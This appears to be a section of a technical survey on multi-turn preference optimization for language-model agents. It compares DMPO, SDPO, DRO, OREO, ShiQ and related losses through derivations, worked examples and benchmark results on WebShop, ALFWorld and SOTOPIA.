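Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), whose method *SDPO* trains on equally long segments of two dialogues, make two objections to the derivation. One is that Shi and colleagues count the discount twice by multiplying each reward by $\gamma^t$ when the occupancy already contains that factor. This objection seems mistaken. The occupancy's factor cancels in the ratio, and the average reward under a discounted occupancy is a discounted sum of rewards, so the judge's total should contain the discount too.

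Dropping it would also not produce the loss that Ma and colleagues use, which weights every turn in a segment equally. Substituting their occupancies into their undiscounted sum gives the turns of a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1. The ordinary policy penalty gives equal weights when the history determines the observations.

Their other objection, that nothing in the theory justifies dividing by length, is sound. The division makes the constant cancel, but it also assumes that the judge prefers the larger average reward per turn instead of the larger discounted total. Suppose the environment pays its reward only at the end and $\gamma = 0.9$. A perfect result after fourteen turns has an average of 0.033, while a result worth a third as much after five turns has an average of 0.053. A judge who followed this rule would usually prefer the quick, poor attempt. In the experiments with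 DMPO, however, the preferred trajectory was always the expert's.

### DMPO against the ordinary loss

Shi and colleagues tested the loss in the three environments that Song and colleagues used: WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (elementary experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). All three score an attempt between 0 and 1. As in the earlier work, they paired expert trajectories with attempts by models fine-tuned on those trajectories, and treated the models' attempts as the rejected trajectories. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The "noisy" setting used attempts with repeated actions or meaningless words, while the "clean" setting excluded such attempts.

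The noisy setting provides the direct comparison between the two losses. Each figure is the average reward over three random seeds, and "unseen" means kinds of task that were not in training.

| Test set | Llama-2, DPO | Llama-2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
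| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference in the table is its fall from 0.474 to 0.433 on ALFWorld. The average gain over all ten is about 0.006. Some gains are tiny, such as Mistral's 0.005 on the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, which amounts to less than one task. DMPO also had an extra parameter to tune, $\gamma$, with ten candidate values.

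In the clean setting, Shi and colleagues used Llama-2 to compare DMPO with Song and colleagues' iterative method, which trains with the ordinary loss. DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop against 0.698, and 0.617 on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks against 0.611. The gap was wider on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, at 0.724 against 0.685. Removing the noisy attempts raised DMPO's score on those seen tasks from 0.619 to 0.724, a much larger gain than the 0.018 from switching from DPO to DMPO on noisy data.

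For both Llama-2 and Mistral, the best value of $\gamma$ on WebShop was smaller with noisy data than with clean data. A plausible reason is that repetition and nonsense fill the later turns of failed attempts, and a small $\gamma$ gives those turns little weight. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the second turn counts a tenth as much as the first, so the model is trained almost entirely on the first turn.

A single WebShop example, though weak evidence about the loss, illustrates how emphasizing early turns might help. The task was to buy green velvet dining chairs for under $200. The DPO-trained model omitted the price limit from its first search plan, bought chairs that exceeded it, and received a reward of 0.33. The DMPO-trained model included the limit in its first turn and earned the full reward, although it wrongly described a $173.99 set as slightly over budget.

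Shi and colleagues also compared the trained models on MT-Bench, a general test of two-turn conversations. The DMPO-trained models won more often than they lost, especially in the second turn. After training on ScienceWorld, for example, they won 28.8% of the second-turn comparisons, lost 12.5%, and tied the rest.

Later work has added little evidence that DMPO outperforms the ordinary loss. Ma and colleagues trained models with both losses on the same data for SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which GPT-4o rates how well an agent reaches its goal and maintains the relationship. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rating was 5.43 for DMPO and 5.45 for the ordinary loss. With a Mistral model, DMPO scored 0.04 and 0.03 higher on goals and the same or 0.01 lower on relationships. The DMPO loss written in their paper omits the factor $\gamma^t$ from the weights, so the loss they tested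 may differ slightly from the original.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) nevertheless says DMPO effectively addresses the challenges of multi-turn training, and researchers continue to use it. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter model that works in the command line. They sampled two attempts in each of 602 environments and kept the pairs in which one attempt passed more of the automatic checks. The average success rate over three benchmarks rose from 13.66% to 14.49%. One benchmark fell slightly, from 14.69% to 14.38%, and the gain on Terminal Bench 2.0, from 4.78% to 6.10%, was smaller than the reported spread of 1.83 points for the starting model. Peng and colleagues compared DMPO only with the fine-tuned model they started from, so we can't tell from their results whether the ordinary loss would have done as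 well.

The declining weights may suit such tasks poorly. The expert trajectories in the same project averaged 27 turns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last turn of an attempt that long would have less than 1% of the first turn's weight, even if it contained the decisive command.

### Why length can matter anyway

There is better evidence that long rejected trajectories harm training. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy trajectories on ScienceWorld into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the rejected trajectories got longer, the Mistral model trained with DPO quickly got worse, while the one trained with DMPO largely kept its performance. They attribute this difference to DMPO's division by trajectory length, but DMPO also shifts weight to the early turns, and they did not test the two changes separately.

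The loss sums over turns, which suggests a simpler explanation than an uncancelled constant. Suppose training lowers every turn's log-ratio by the same amount, $\delta$, in a pair whose preferred trajectory has five turns and whose rejected trajectory has fourteen. Under the ordinary loss, the preferred trajectory's margin rises by $9\beta\delta$, although the model has learned nothing about which turns are better. With $\gamma = 0.9$, DMPO's weights sum to 2.8 for five turns and 5.8 for fourteen, so the same change raises the margin by only about $3\beta\delta$, which weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it.

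An experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. When they paired three rejected turns with one preferred turn, or five rejected with three preferred, training collapsed and the models could no longer hold a conversation. When they reversed the numbers, the models still worked but did worse than models trained on segments of equal length. They attribute the effect of unequal lengths to the uncancelled constant. The shortcut would also explain why only the pairs with more rejected turns led to collapse.

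Length normalization was used earlier in training on single answers. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a loss that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference policy. Shi and colleagues present their derivation as a theoretical explanation of why this works, since dividing by length removes the normalizing term. But in single-turn DPO that term cancels without any division, and DMPO with only one turn is identical to DPO, so the derivation can't explain gains in the single-turn case. In *SimPO*'s experiments, adding length normalization to DPO itself did not help consistently. It produced a significant gain in only one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias, which suggests that it corrects a flaw in the data.

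Recent work on agents handles length in other ways. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, takes the plain average of the turns' log-probabilities. This removes the shortcut completely, because lowering every turn's log-probability equally changes both averages by the same amount, but the original derivation compares totals rather than averages. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) aligns the steps of two phone-use trajectories and fills the gaps with placeholder actions. It then reduces the placeholders' influence on the loss and gives more weight to steps that reflect the user's privacy preferences.

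*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids unequal numbers of turns by comparing two single actions from the same state. The actions can still differ in length, so it divides $\beta$ by the square root of the number of tokens in the longer action. Applying the same factor to both log-ratios keeps long actions from dominating training without changing which action the loss favours.

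## Can a value function or a different model of preference remove the remaining bias?

DMPO changes how much each turn counts but doesn't remove the transition noise. Removing it requires separating the quality of the model's decisions from the luck of the replies that followed. A training method can estimate that luck and correct for it, or developers can collect judgments that luck doesn't affect.

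### Correcting each comparison for luck

With $\hat{C}$ for the estimated transition noise of a trajectory, the correction that Xiong and colleagues suggest becomes a margin inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(A_\theta(\tau^w) + \hat{C}(\tau^w) - A_\theta(\tau^l) - \hat{C}(\tau^l)\Big)$$

In the earlier choice between a safe reply and a risky one, the noise was 6 when the risky reply turned out well, −2 when it turned out badly, and zero for the safe reply. Under the optimal policy, the risky reply's log-ratio is 1 higher than the safe reply's. With the margins added, the implied probability that the risky dialogue wins is $\sigma(1+6)$, or 99.9%, after the good outcome and $\sigma(1-2)$, or 27%, after the bad one. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the risky dialogue with exactly these probabilities, so the loss is lowest at the optimal policy. That policy takes the risk 73% of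 the time, compared with 45% under the uncorrected loss.

This result depends on accurate margins. Suppose the estimates are 3 and −1, which have the right sign but half the right size. The trained policy then takes the risk 52% of the time, which recovers only a quarter of what was lost.

The correction also depends on Bradley-Terry labels. When the dialogue with the higher reward is always labeled as preferred, the uncorrected loss gives 25%, and adding the exact margins lowers this to 7%. The corrected loss assumes that the risky dialogue wins some comparisons even after a bad outcome. When it never does, training underestimates the value of the risky reply.

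Estimating $C$ takes more than a value network, because it requires an average over possible user replies, and a recorded conversation contains only one reply to each turn. Xiong and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo estimation, which here means sampling several replies to the same turn and averaging their values. This requires a simulated user who resembles real users. The soft values also depend on the size of the rewards, so a developer who has only comparisons must first fit a reward model. Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for random environments, but for a different algorithm, which estimates the reward and the environment's transition probabilities and then plans with them.

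### Learning from scores with a value function

If every trajectory comes with a numerical score, training doesn't need pairs at all. In DPO, the second answer is there to cancel the normalizing term. A method can learn that term instead, as Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, do with direct reward optimization (DRO). Its data are single answers with a score, such as a user's thumbs up or down, and its loss is

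$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

averaged over the dataset. A separate network learns $V(x)$, the soft value of the prompt. The optimal policy and its value function bring the loss to zero, and nothing else does if the data cover every answer that the reference policy could give.

This squared error averages out luck in the score, as the regression of Gao and colleagues does, but needs only one reply from each state instead of two. If we treat the first reply in the safe-or-risky example as the whole answer, the loss fits average scores of 2 for the risky reply and 1 for the safe one. It then gives the correct 73% and a value of 1.62 for the starting state.

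DRO trains a second network to estimate values and has to keep it in memory alongside the two models that DPO needs. To avoid this, Richemond and colleagues tried using one network for both the policy and the values, but the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model dropped from 76.6% to 55.5%.

Errors in the value network also carry over to the policy. If $V$ stays fixed at an inaccurate estimate while training finds the best policy for it, $\pi_V$, then

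$$\left|\log \frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \le \frac{2}{\beta} \max_{y'} \left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}\right)\right|$$

where $V^{\pi_V}$ is the value function that fits $\pi_V$ best and $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor in front is 20. The last bracket is zero if the trained policy wrote the data itself, so value errors matter most in offline training.

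Richemond and colleagues tested DRO only on single answers, using T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also learns from unpaired answers but replaces the value network with a simplifying assumption. DRO won 63.4% of the comparisons at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger, with another language model as judge.

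### The same idea at every step

Offline reasoning optimization (OREO), from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, extends this idea to long trajectories. It needs unpaired attempts with a reward at the end, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the history determines the observations, the value of any state equals the final reward minus the scaled log-ratios still to come. OREO measures how far the two networks are from satisfying this equation at each step:

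$$\delta_h = V_\phi(s_h) - r(\tau) + \beta \sum_{i=h}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Both the value network $V_\phi$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ learn by reducing the average of $\delta_h^2$. The policy update at step $h$ holds the log-ratios of later steps fixed. A small additional KL penalty keeps training stable. In the standard version each token is a step, but a version that treats a whole line of reasoning as one step did about as well.

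The trajectory-level DPO loss uses this equation only at the starting state. Enforcing it at every step lets the value network identify where an attempt went wrong. In one solution to a school math problem, the estimated value fell from 0.82 to 0.39 at the mistaken step "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80". The policy's log-ratios changed much less, and in a harder problem they favoured the wrong step. These are two chosen cases, but an ablation also supports enforcing the equation at every step. Accuracy on the math tests was lower when Wang and colleagues kept the value network but enforced the equation only at the start.

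The table gives the percentage of problems or tasks solved. The math results come from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the household results from a MiniCPM model with 2 billion. Rejection sampling means further fine-tuning on successful attempts only.

| Method | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (competition math) | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 73.5 | 47.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
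| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

On the 134 unseen household tasks, OREO solved about 13 more than DPO. On the 140 seen tasks, it solved only two more than rejection sampling. These comparisons somewhat favour OREO, because it trained for three epochs (passes over the data) while DPO and rejection sampling trained for one. When OREO and KTO were both used to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model for two epochs, OREO still led on both math tests, scoring 85.9% against KTO's 82.5% on GSM8K and 49.2% against 46.9% on MATH.

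The value network remains useful after training. In ALFWorld, sampling five actions at each turn and taking the one with the highest estimated value raised the success rate further, but sampling more than five added little. On MATH problems, using the values to guide a search over reasoning steps improved accuracy by up to 17.9% relative to always taking the most likely token.

### Storing the value in the model's own scores

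ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", avoids the second network. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model has one spare number in each state. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, use it to hold the soft value. With $v_\theta(s)$ for the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, their loss for a reward at the end is

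$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ShiQ}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(r(\tau) - \beta \sum_{i=h}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} - \beta\big(v_\theta(s_h) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_h)\big)\right)^2$$

averaged over the dataset. This is OREO's equation with a difference between two sets of logits in place of the value network. Suppose that each reply in the safe-or-risky example is a single token and that the reference model gives both a logit of 0. At the optimum the risky reply has a logit of 2 and the safe one a logit of 1, which are their soft Q-values. The softmax turns these into 73% and 27%, and $v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}$ is 1.62, the soft value of the starting state. Subtracting $v_{\text{ref}}$ means that the reference model already satisfies the equation if all rewards are zero, so training changes nothing without a reason in the data.

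ShiQ can also use rewards that arrive during a trajectory. Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BFCL-V3, a test of calling software functions over several turns. ShiQ reached a higher reward than both the trajectory-level DPO loss and a pairwise method that regresses on scores. But the experiment had only 160 training and 40 test samples, and ShiQ was trained with rewards for individual turns while the other methods used only totals. A toy problem on a five-by-five grid suggests that turn-level rewards matter a good deal. All three methods reached the goal when it carried the only reward, but when part of the reward lay along the way, only ShiQ consistently collected both parts.

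ShiQ earned a higher reward than DRO in a single-turn test of helpfulness and harmlessness. The version of DRO in that test had no value network, so the result doesn't show whether the extra degree of freedom in the logits can replace one.

### What happens when replies are random

OREO and ShiQ both start from the equation for deterministic environments. When replies are random, the error at each step also includes the randomness of all later replies. This does no harm in the safe-or-risky example, where both methods reach 73%, because the second turn offers no choice and the squared error averages out the randomness.

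The two methods differ when the model has real choices to make after the random reply. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ShiQ's loss becomes biased in this case. ShiQ can reduce the first turn's error by making the later turns in the dataset more likely after a lucky reply and less likely after an unlucky one, regardless of their quality. These distortions average out if the current policy generated the data, but ShiQ's experiments were offline.

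OREO holds later log-ratios fixed when it adjusts a turn, which removes this source of bias. The remaining randomness averages to zero, so apart from the effect of the small extra penalty, the optimal policy is still a stationary point of training. Wang and colleagues give a different reason for fixing the later terms, which is to keep the gradient on the same scale at every step. They don't test random replies, so this advantage over ShiQ is theoretical for now.

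Some later methods estimate the value before training the policy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes one such method, A*-PO, which estimates the optimal value function offline and then fits fresh answers with a simple regression, using one per prompt. Applying the single-answer formula for the soft value directly to whole conversations would bring back the undue optimism about lucky replies. In the safe-or-risky example, it would put the value of the starting state at 5.9 instead of 1.62.

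### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

All of these corrections assume that preferences reflect the rewards that actually resulted. Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna and colleagues, assumes instead that people judge how good the decisions were. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, describes this method as using a regret model of preferences. Regret is the amount by which a decision falls short of the best available one. The paper also says that the method extends direct training from generating a single answer token by token to making sequential decisions in general.

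The regret model puts the sum of the turns' advantages, $Q_h - V_h$, where Bradley-Terry has the reward:

$$p(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\left(\sum_h \big(Q_h - V_h\big)(\tau^1) - \sum_h \big(Q_h - V_h\big)(\tau^2)\right)$$

Each advantage equals the turn's scaled log-ratio under the optimal policy, even in a random environment, so substituting the policy being trained for the optimal one gives the trajectory-level loss again. This time the derivation produces no transition noise, because a Q-value already averages over the possible replies. The derivation also doesn't require the two trajectories to start from the same state. The same loss can therefore be biased or exact, depending on what the judges based their preferences on.

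Shi and colleagues list contrastive preference learning among the methods that accept only pairs of equal length. The derivation above doesn't require equal lengths, but a version without a reference policy would. If the objective rewards variety in the policy's choices instead of penalizing departures from a reference, the advantage of a turn becomes $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is never positive. With $\beta = 1$ and a probability of 0.5 for every turn, a five-turn attempt scores −3.5 and a fourteen-turn attempt scores −9.7, even though every turn was equally probable. Measuring each turn against a reference policy removes this automatic penalty on longer attempts.

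In the safe-or-risky example, a judge of decisions compares the risky reply's Q-value of 2 with the safe reply's Q-value of 1. The risky reply wins 73% of these comparisons regardless of the outcome, so the trained policy takes the risk 73% of the time. But this judge must know that the risky reply succeeds one time in four, and must prefer it even in most of the dialogues where it failed. Annotators who read a finished conversation can see the result and may not know the odds. If they judged half of the comparisons by outcome and the rest by Q-value, the policy would take the risk 59% of the time. If they judged more than about 83% by outcome, it would favour the safe reply.

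Labels from an automatic check of the final result are necessarily based on the outcome. Developers can get closer to Q-values by continuing a conversation several times from the same turn and averaging the results. Xiong and colleagues point out that some process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, already learn from such averages, though without the KL penalty. Accurate averages require many continuations when outcomes vary widely. Rewards after the risky reply have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 48 complete continuations, and that error is still half the difference between the two replies.

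## Should the loss cover one turn, a segment or the whole dialogue?

However good a judge's verdict on a dialogue is, training has to turn it into changes to individual turns. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a paper on language models that invent tool calls, writes out the gradient of the DPO loss for a single answer. With several turns it becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\left(\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\right)$$

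averaged over the pairs, where $m$ is the margin inside the sigmoid. Training pushes up every turn that the loss covers in the preferred dialogue and pushes down every turn that it covers in the rejected one, all with the same factor. Whoever chooses the turns in the loss therefore also chooses which turns get credit and blame.

The SDPO paper, by Kong, Ma and colleagues, gives an example in which two characters, Isabelle and Amara, plan a weekend. The model plays Isabelle, who wants to go camping, while Amara wants to stay in town. Isabelle proposes a camping trip and Amara suggests a local park. Isabelle then praises campfires and mentions a nearby campsite, Amara suggests a hotel instead, and Isabelle gives in. She scores 2 out of 10 for reaching her goal. A second version branches off after Amara's first reply. Isabelle accepts the park but suggests one easy night of camping as a trial,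 Amara becomes curious, and Isabelle offers to look for campsites. This time she scores 6.

A whole-dialogue loss would normally compare the failed dialogue with a new one that starts from scratch. It lowers the probability of Isabelle's opening proposal, which did no harm, and of her polite goodbyes. The same opening occurs in successful dialogues, where training raises its probability. This kind of error therefore averages out with enough data, but it may not with only about a thousand pairs. And if Amara happens to be more agreeable in the new dialogue, the loss credits Isabelle's turns for the better result.

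A single-turn loss compares only the two versions of Isabelle's second message. This avoids training on her opening, but it also leaves out the offer to look for campsites, which made the trial night a concrete plan.

We can measure this loss of information in the Lisbon dialogue, where asking about children leads to a plan worth 3 or 0 and guessing leads to one worth 1 or 0. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, the reference policy chooses evenly between the plans, and a Bradley-Terry judge compares the finished dialogues. Asking then wins 65% of the time, so a loss on the first turn alone trains the model to ask 65% of the time, compared with 85% under the optimal policy. This loss credits asking only for the plans that the untrained model writes after it hears the answer. If the model first learned from other pairs to write better plans and then generated new dialogues, asking would win 87% of them.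 That is slightly too high because these labels ignore the penalty on the second turn. Single-turn losses can therefore learn a strategy that spans several turns, but they may need newly generated dialogues to do so.

### How SDPO chooses a segment

Segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO) trains on a few consecutive turns. Kong and colleagues developed it for SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations such as negotiations and joint projects. Each task gives two characters a scenario, a profile and a private goal. Kong and colleagues use the two of the benchmark's seven scores on which GPT-4o's ratings agree closely with people's: goal completion, from 0 to 10, and the relationship between the characters, from −5 to 5.

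They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues by GPT-4-turbo. The resulting model then talked to itself and to GPT-4o in new scenarios, and every dialogue with a goal score below 7 became a candidate for the rejected side. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out a faulty turn, meaning one that was important for the goal and that the model could have handled better.
2. The model restarts from the history before that turn and produces five complete dialogues. The one with the highest goal score becomes the preferred dialogue, with the relationship score as a tie-breaker. If it doesn't improve on the original, the case is dropped.
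3. GPT-4o reads both dialogues and selects the part of the better one that explains its higher score, starting at the first turn that differs.
4. The rejected segment starts at the same point in the failed dialogue and has the same length.

In the camping example, the selected segment runs from Isabelle's second message to her third, with Amara's reply in between. Kong and colleagues count that as a length of three, because they include the other speaker's messages. About 89% of the 1,019 pairs have this length, so a typical segment contains just two of the model's own turns. For $k$ such turns, beginning with the faulty turn $e$, the loss is

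$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1} \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)\right)$$

Three of the researchers checked 40 random pairs by hand. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of the faulty turn correct in 27 cases, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2. Their ratings of its segment choices were similar. They could usually see that a choice was reasonable, but not whether it was the best one.

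### Results on SOTOPIA

The table gives average scores for the Llama model. "ETO" is the whole-dialogue loss of Song and colleagues, and "DPO" covers only the first turn that differs between the two dialogues in each SDPO pair.

| Training | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, self-chat | Relationship, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned base | 7.81 | 7.53 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
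| DPO | 7.95 | 7.80 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 3.37 | 2.98 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 3.39 | 3.03 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 3.69 | 3.16 |

SDPO also came first with a Mistral model. Fine-tuning on the preferred dialogues alone left the self-chat goal score at 7.76, so the gain depends on the contrast with failed dialogues. But SDPO's lead over ETO shrinks from 0.27 in self-chat, where the trained model plays both characters, to 0.11 when the partner is GPT-4o. A more accommodating partner may account for part of the larger lead in self-chat.

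These results come from a single test run without error bars, although Kong and colleagues say the scores were stable. GPT-4o also finds the faulty turns, selects the segments, serves as a conversation partner in training and testing, and rates the results. The model trained with SDPO may therefore have partly learned to negotiate in ways that GPT-4o rates highly.

ETO's preferred dialogues were generated from the first turn, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. An ablation that varies segment length comes closer to isolating it. The segment lengths again include the other speaker's messages.

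| Rejected segment | Preferred segment | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o's choice | same length | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| everything from the faulty turn | everything from the faulty turn | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed |

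Extending the loss from one of the model's turns to two gives the largest gain. Kong and colleagues tracked probabilities during training and found that the single-turn loss barely changed the gap between preferred and rejected messages later in the segment, which likely explains the gain. Extending the loss to the end of the dialogue did worse than covering two or three turns.

The benefit of letting GPT-4o choose the length is less certain. Its choice differs from the fixed length of three in only 110 of the 1,019 pairs, yet the self-chat score is 0.16 higher. Kong and colleagues credit the automatic selection for the gain, but each setting was run only once, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

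### Does the theory require equal lengths?

Kong and colleagues use DMPO's occupancy penalty, which adds the same $\beta \log Z$ to the reward of every turn, so these terms cancel only if the preferred and rejected segments have the same number of turns.

The SDPO loss doesn't follow from that argument, though. As noted under DMPO, adding up the rewards in this way gives earlier turns more weight, whereas SDPO weights all turns equally. Taken literally, the printed formula also leaves out the latest turn's probability, so a segment of one turn would produce no training signal.

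The soft values from the earlier sections lead to a different conclusion, which Kong and colleagues do not consider. When the history determines the observations, the scaled log-ratio of a turn under the optimal policy is the soft value of the next state minus that of the current one. Over a segment, all the values in between cancel:

$$\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V(s_{e+k}) - V(s_e)$$

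If the segment reaches the end of the dialogue, the final reward replaces $V(s_{e+k})$. Both segments start from the same state, so $V(s_e)$ cancels even if their lengths differ. In the Lisbon dialogue, we can compare both turns of the attempt that earned 3 with only the first turn of an attempt that guessed. The total log-ratios under the optimal policy are 1.18 and −1.20. Their difference, 2.38, equals the reward of 3 minus the soft value of 0.62 after guessing.

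So the segments need not be equally long, but where each one ends matters. The loss compares the prospects at the two end points, while the label compares the scores of the finished dialogues. The two comparisons differ by the log-ratios of the turns cut off. Those turns would hardly matter if they were goodbyes, and this justifies GPT-4o's selection better than the cancellation of $Z$ does. In the failed dialogue, however, the end point depends only on the length of the other segment. Kong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the rejected segment may contain harmless turns or miss some of the errors.

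Amara's replies are also partly random, which brings back the transition noise. Shortening the segment doesn't remove this noise from the label, because the score still depends on everything after the segment. Restarting just before the faulty turn removes some of it, because the two dialogues then share all the earlier replies.

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses "segment" for a sentence within a single answer. GPT-4 scores each sentence, and the method pairs the best sentences of the preferred answer with the worst of the rejected one, in equal numbers. These sentences start from different states, so the scores would have to measure how much each sentence improved the answer so far. With Qwen2-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 31.5%, against 29.1% for ordinary DPO, but with Llama-3-8B the two were almost equal.

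### Why did some runs collapse?

The uncancelled $Z$, which Kong and colleagues blame for the collapses, is an unlikely cause. In the gradient at the start of this section, a leftover constant could only change $m$, and therefore the factor $1 - \sigma(m)$. That factor always lies between 0 and 1, so the constant could change the size of an update but not reverse it.

The length shortcut described under DMPO, in which training lowers the probability of every turn, is a better candidate explanation for the collapse because both collapsed settings had one more of the model's turns on the rejected side. A log-probability can fall without limit, and the lost probability has to go to other text, possibly nonsense. When the preferred side has more turns, the shortcut is to raise the probability of every turn, but a log-probability can't rise above zero, which would explain why those runs did badly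 without collapsing. In the setting that covers everything from the faulty turn onward, the longer dialogue is probably sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, which would make the shortcut less reliable.

Preference training can also damage a model when both sides of a pair are one turn long. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on single actions from customer-service tasks, using 16 settings. In the best run, the preferred actions became slightly more likely than under the reference policy, with a log-ratio of +0.03 and a margin of 2.83. Another run reached a margin of 5.05 and ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, but its preferred actions became less likely, with a log-ratio of −1.16. That model lost much of its ability on the airline and retail tasks. The DPO loss depends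 only on the margin, so it can fall while both actions become less likely.

A common safeguard is to keep an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred outputs during preference training. When Chen and Yuille removed this loss from Agentic-DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, fell from 90.9% to 72.5%. *PGPO* (2025), which trains agents to write plans in pseudocode, also reports its largest drop after removing the fine-tuning loss. SDPO has no such loss. A simple test would be to add one to the settings that collapsed. If the runs recovered with the lengths still unequal, $Z$ could not be the cause.

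### Turns and segments in tool use

Researchers working on agents have compared the same three choices. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines all three in hierarchical preference learning (HPL). For the middle level, GPT-4o divides an expert's trajectory into subtasks, such as taking an apple out of the fridge. The reference model then attempts each subtask in the same number of actions. HPL estimates how promising each version is by running five continuations from its end.

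Over three seeds, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5 across household chores, online shopping and database queries with the whole-trajectory loss, 63.8 with a step-level loss and 67.3 with HPL. The first two were practically tied, as they were with a smaller model. But the "step-level" loss also covers many turns, because it compares everything that follows a shared decision point. The names in this literature are unreliable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, classes Song and colleagues' whole-trajectory loss as turn-level.

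Segments probably explain only part of HPL's lead. Removing the segment loss hurt more than removing either of the other two losses, but dividing trajectories into blocks of three actions, regardless of meaning, still gave 66.3. The order of training also mattered. HPL starts with short segments that differ clearly in quality and adds harder ones later. In a separate ablation, using all segments from the start lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3.

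The HPL paper also includes a proof that segments of a suitable length reduce the variance of the loss while adding little bias. The proof requires later rewards to be discounted, and the suitable length grows quickly as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the paper's $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives a length of 637 actions, but the household tasks end after 30. The case for segments of about three actions therefore depends on the experiments.

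Better information about individual steps also requires more model calls. On the household tasks, building the data took about 30,000 calls for the whole-trajectory method, about 220,000 for the segment part of HPL, and about 750,000 for the step-level method. Even so, a success rate estimated from five continuations has a standard error of 0.22 when the true rate is 50%.

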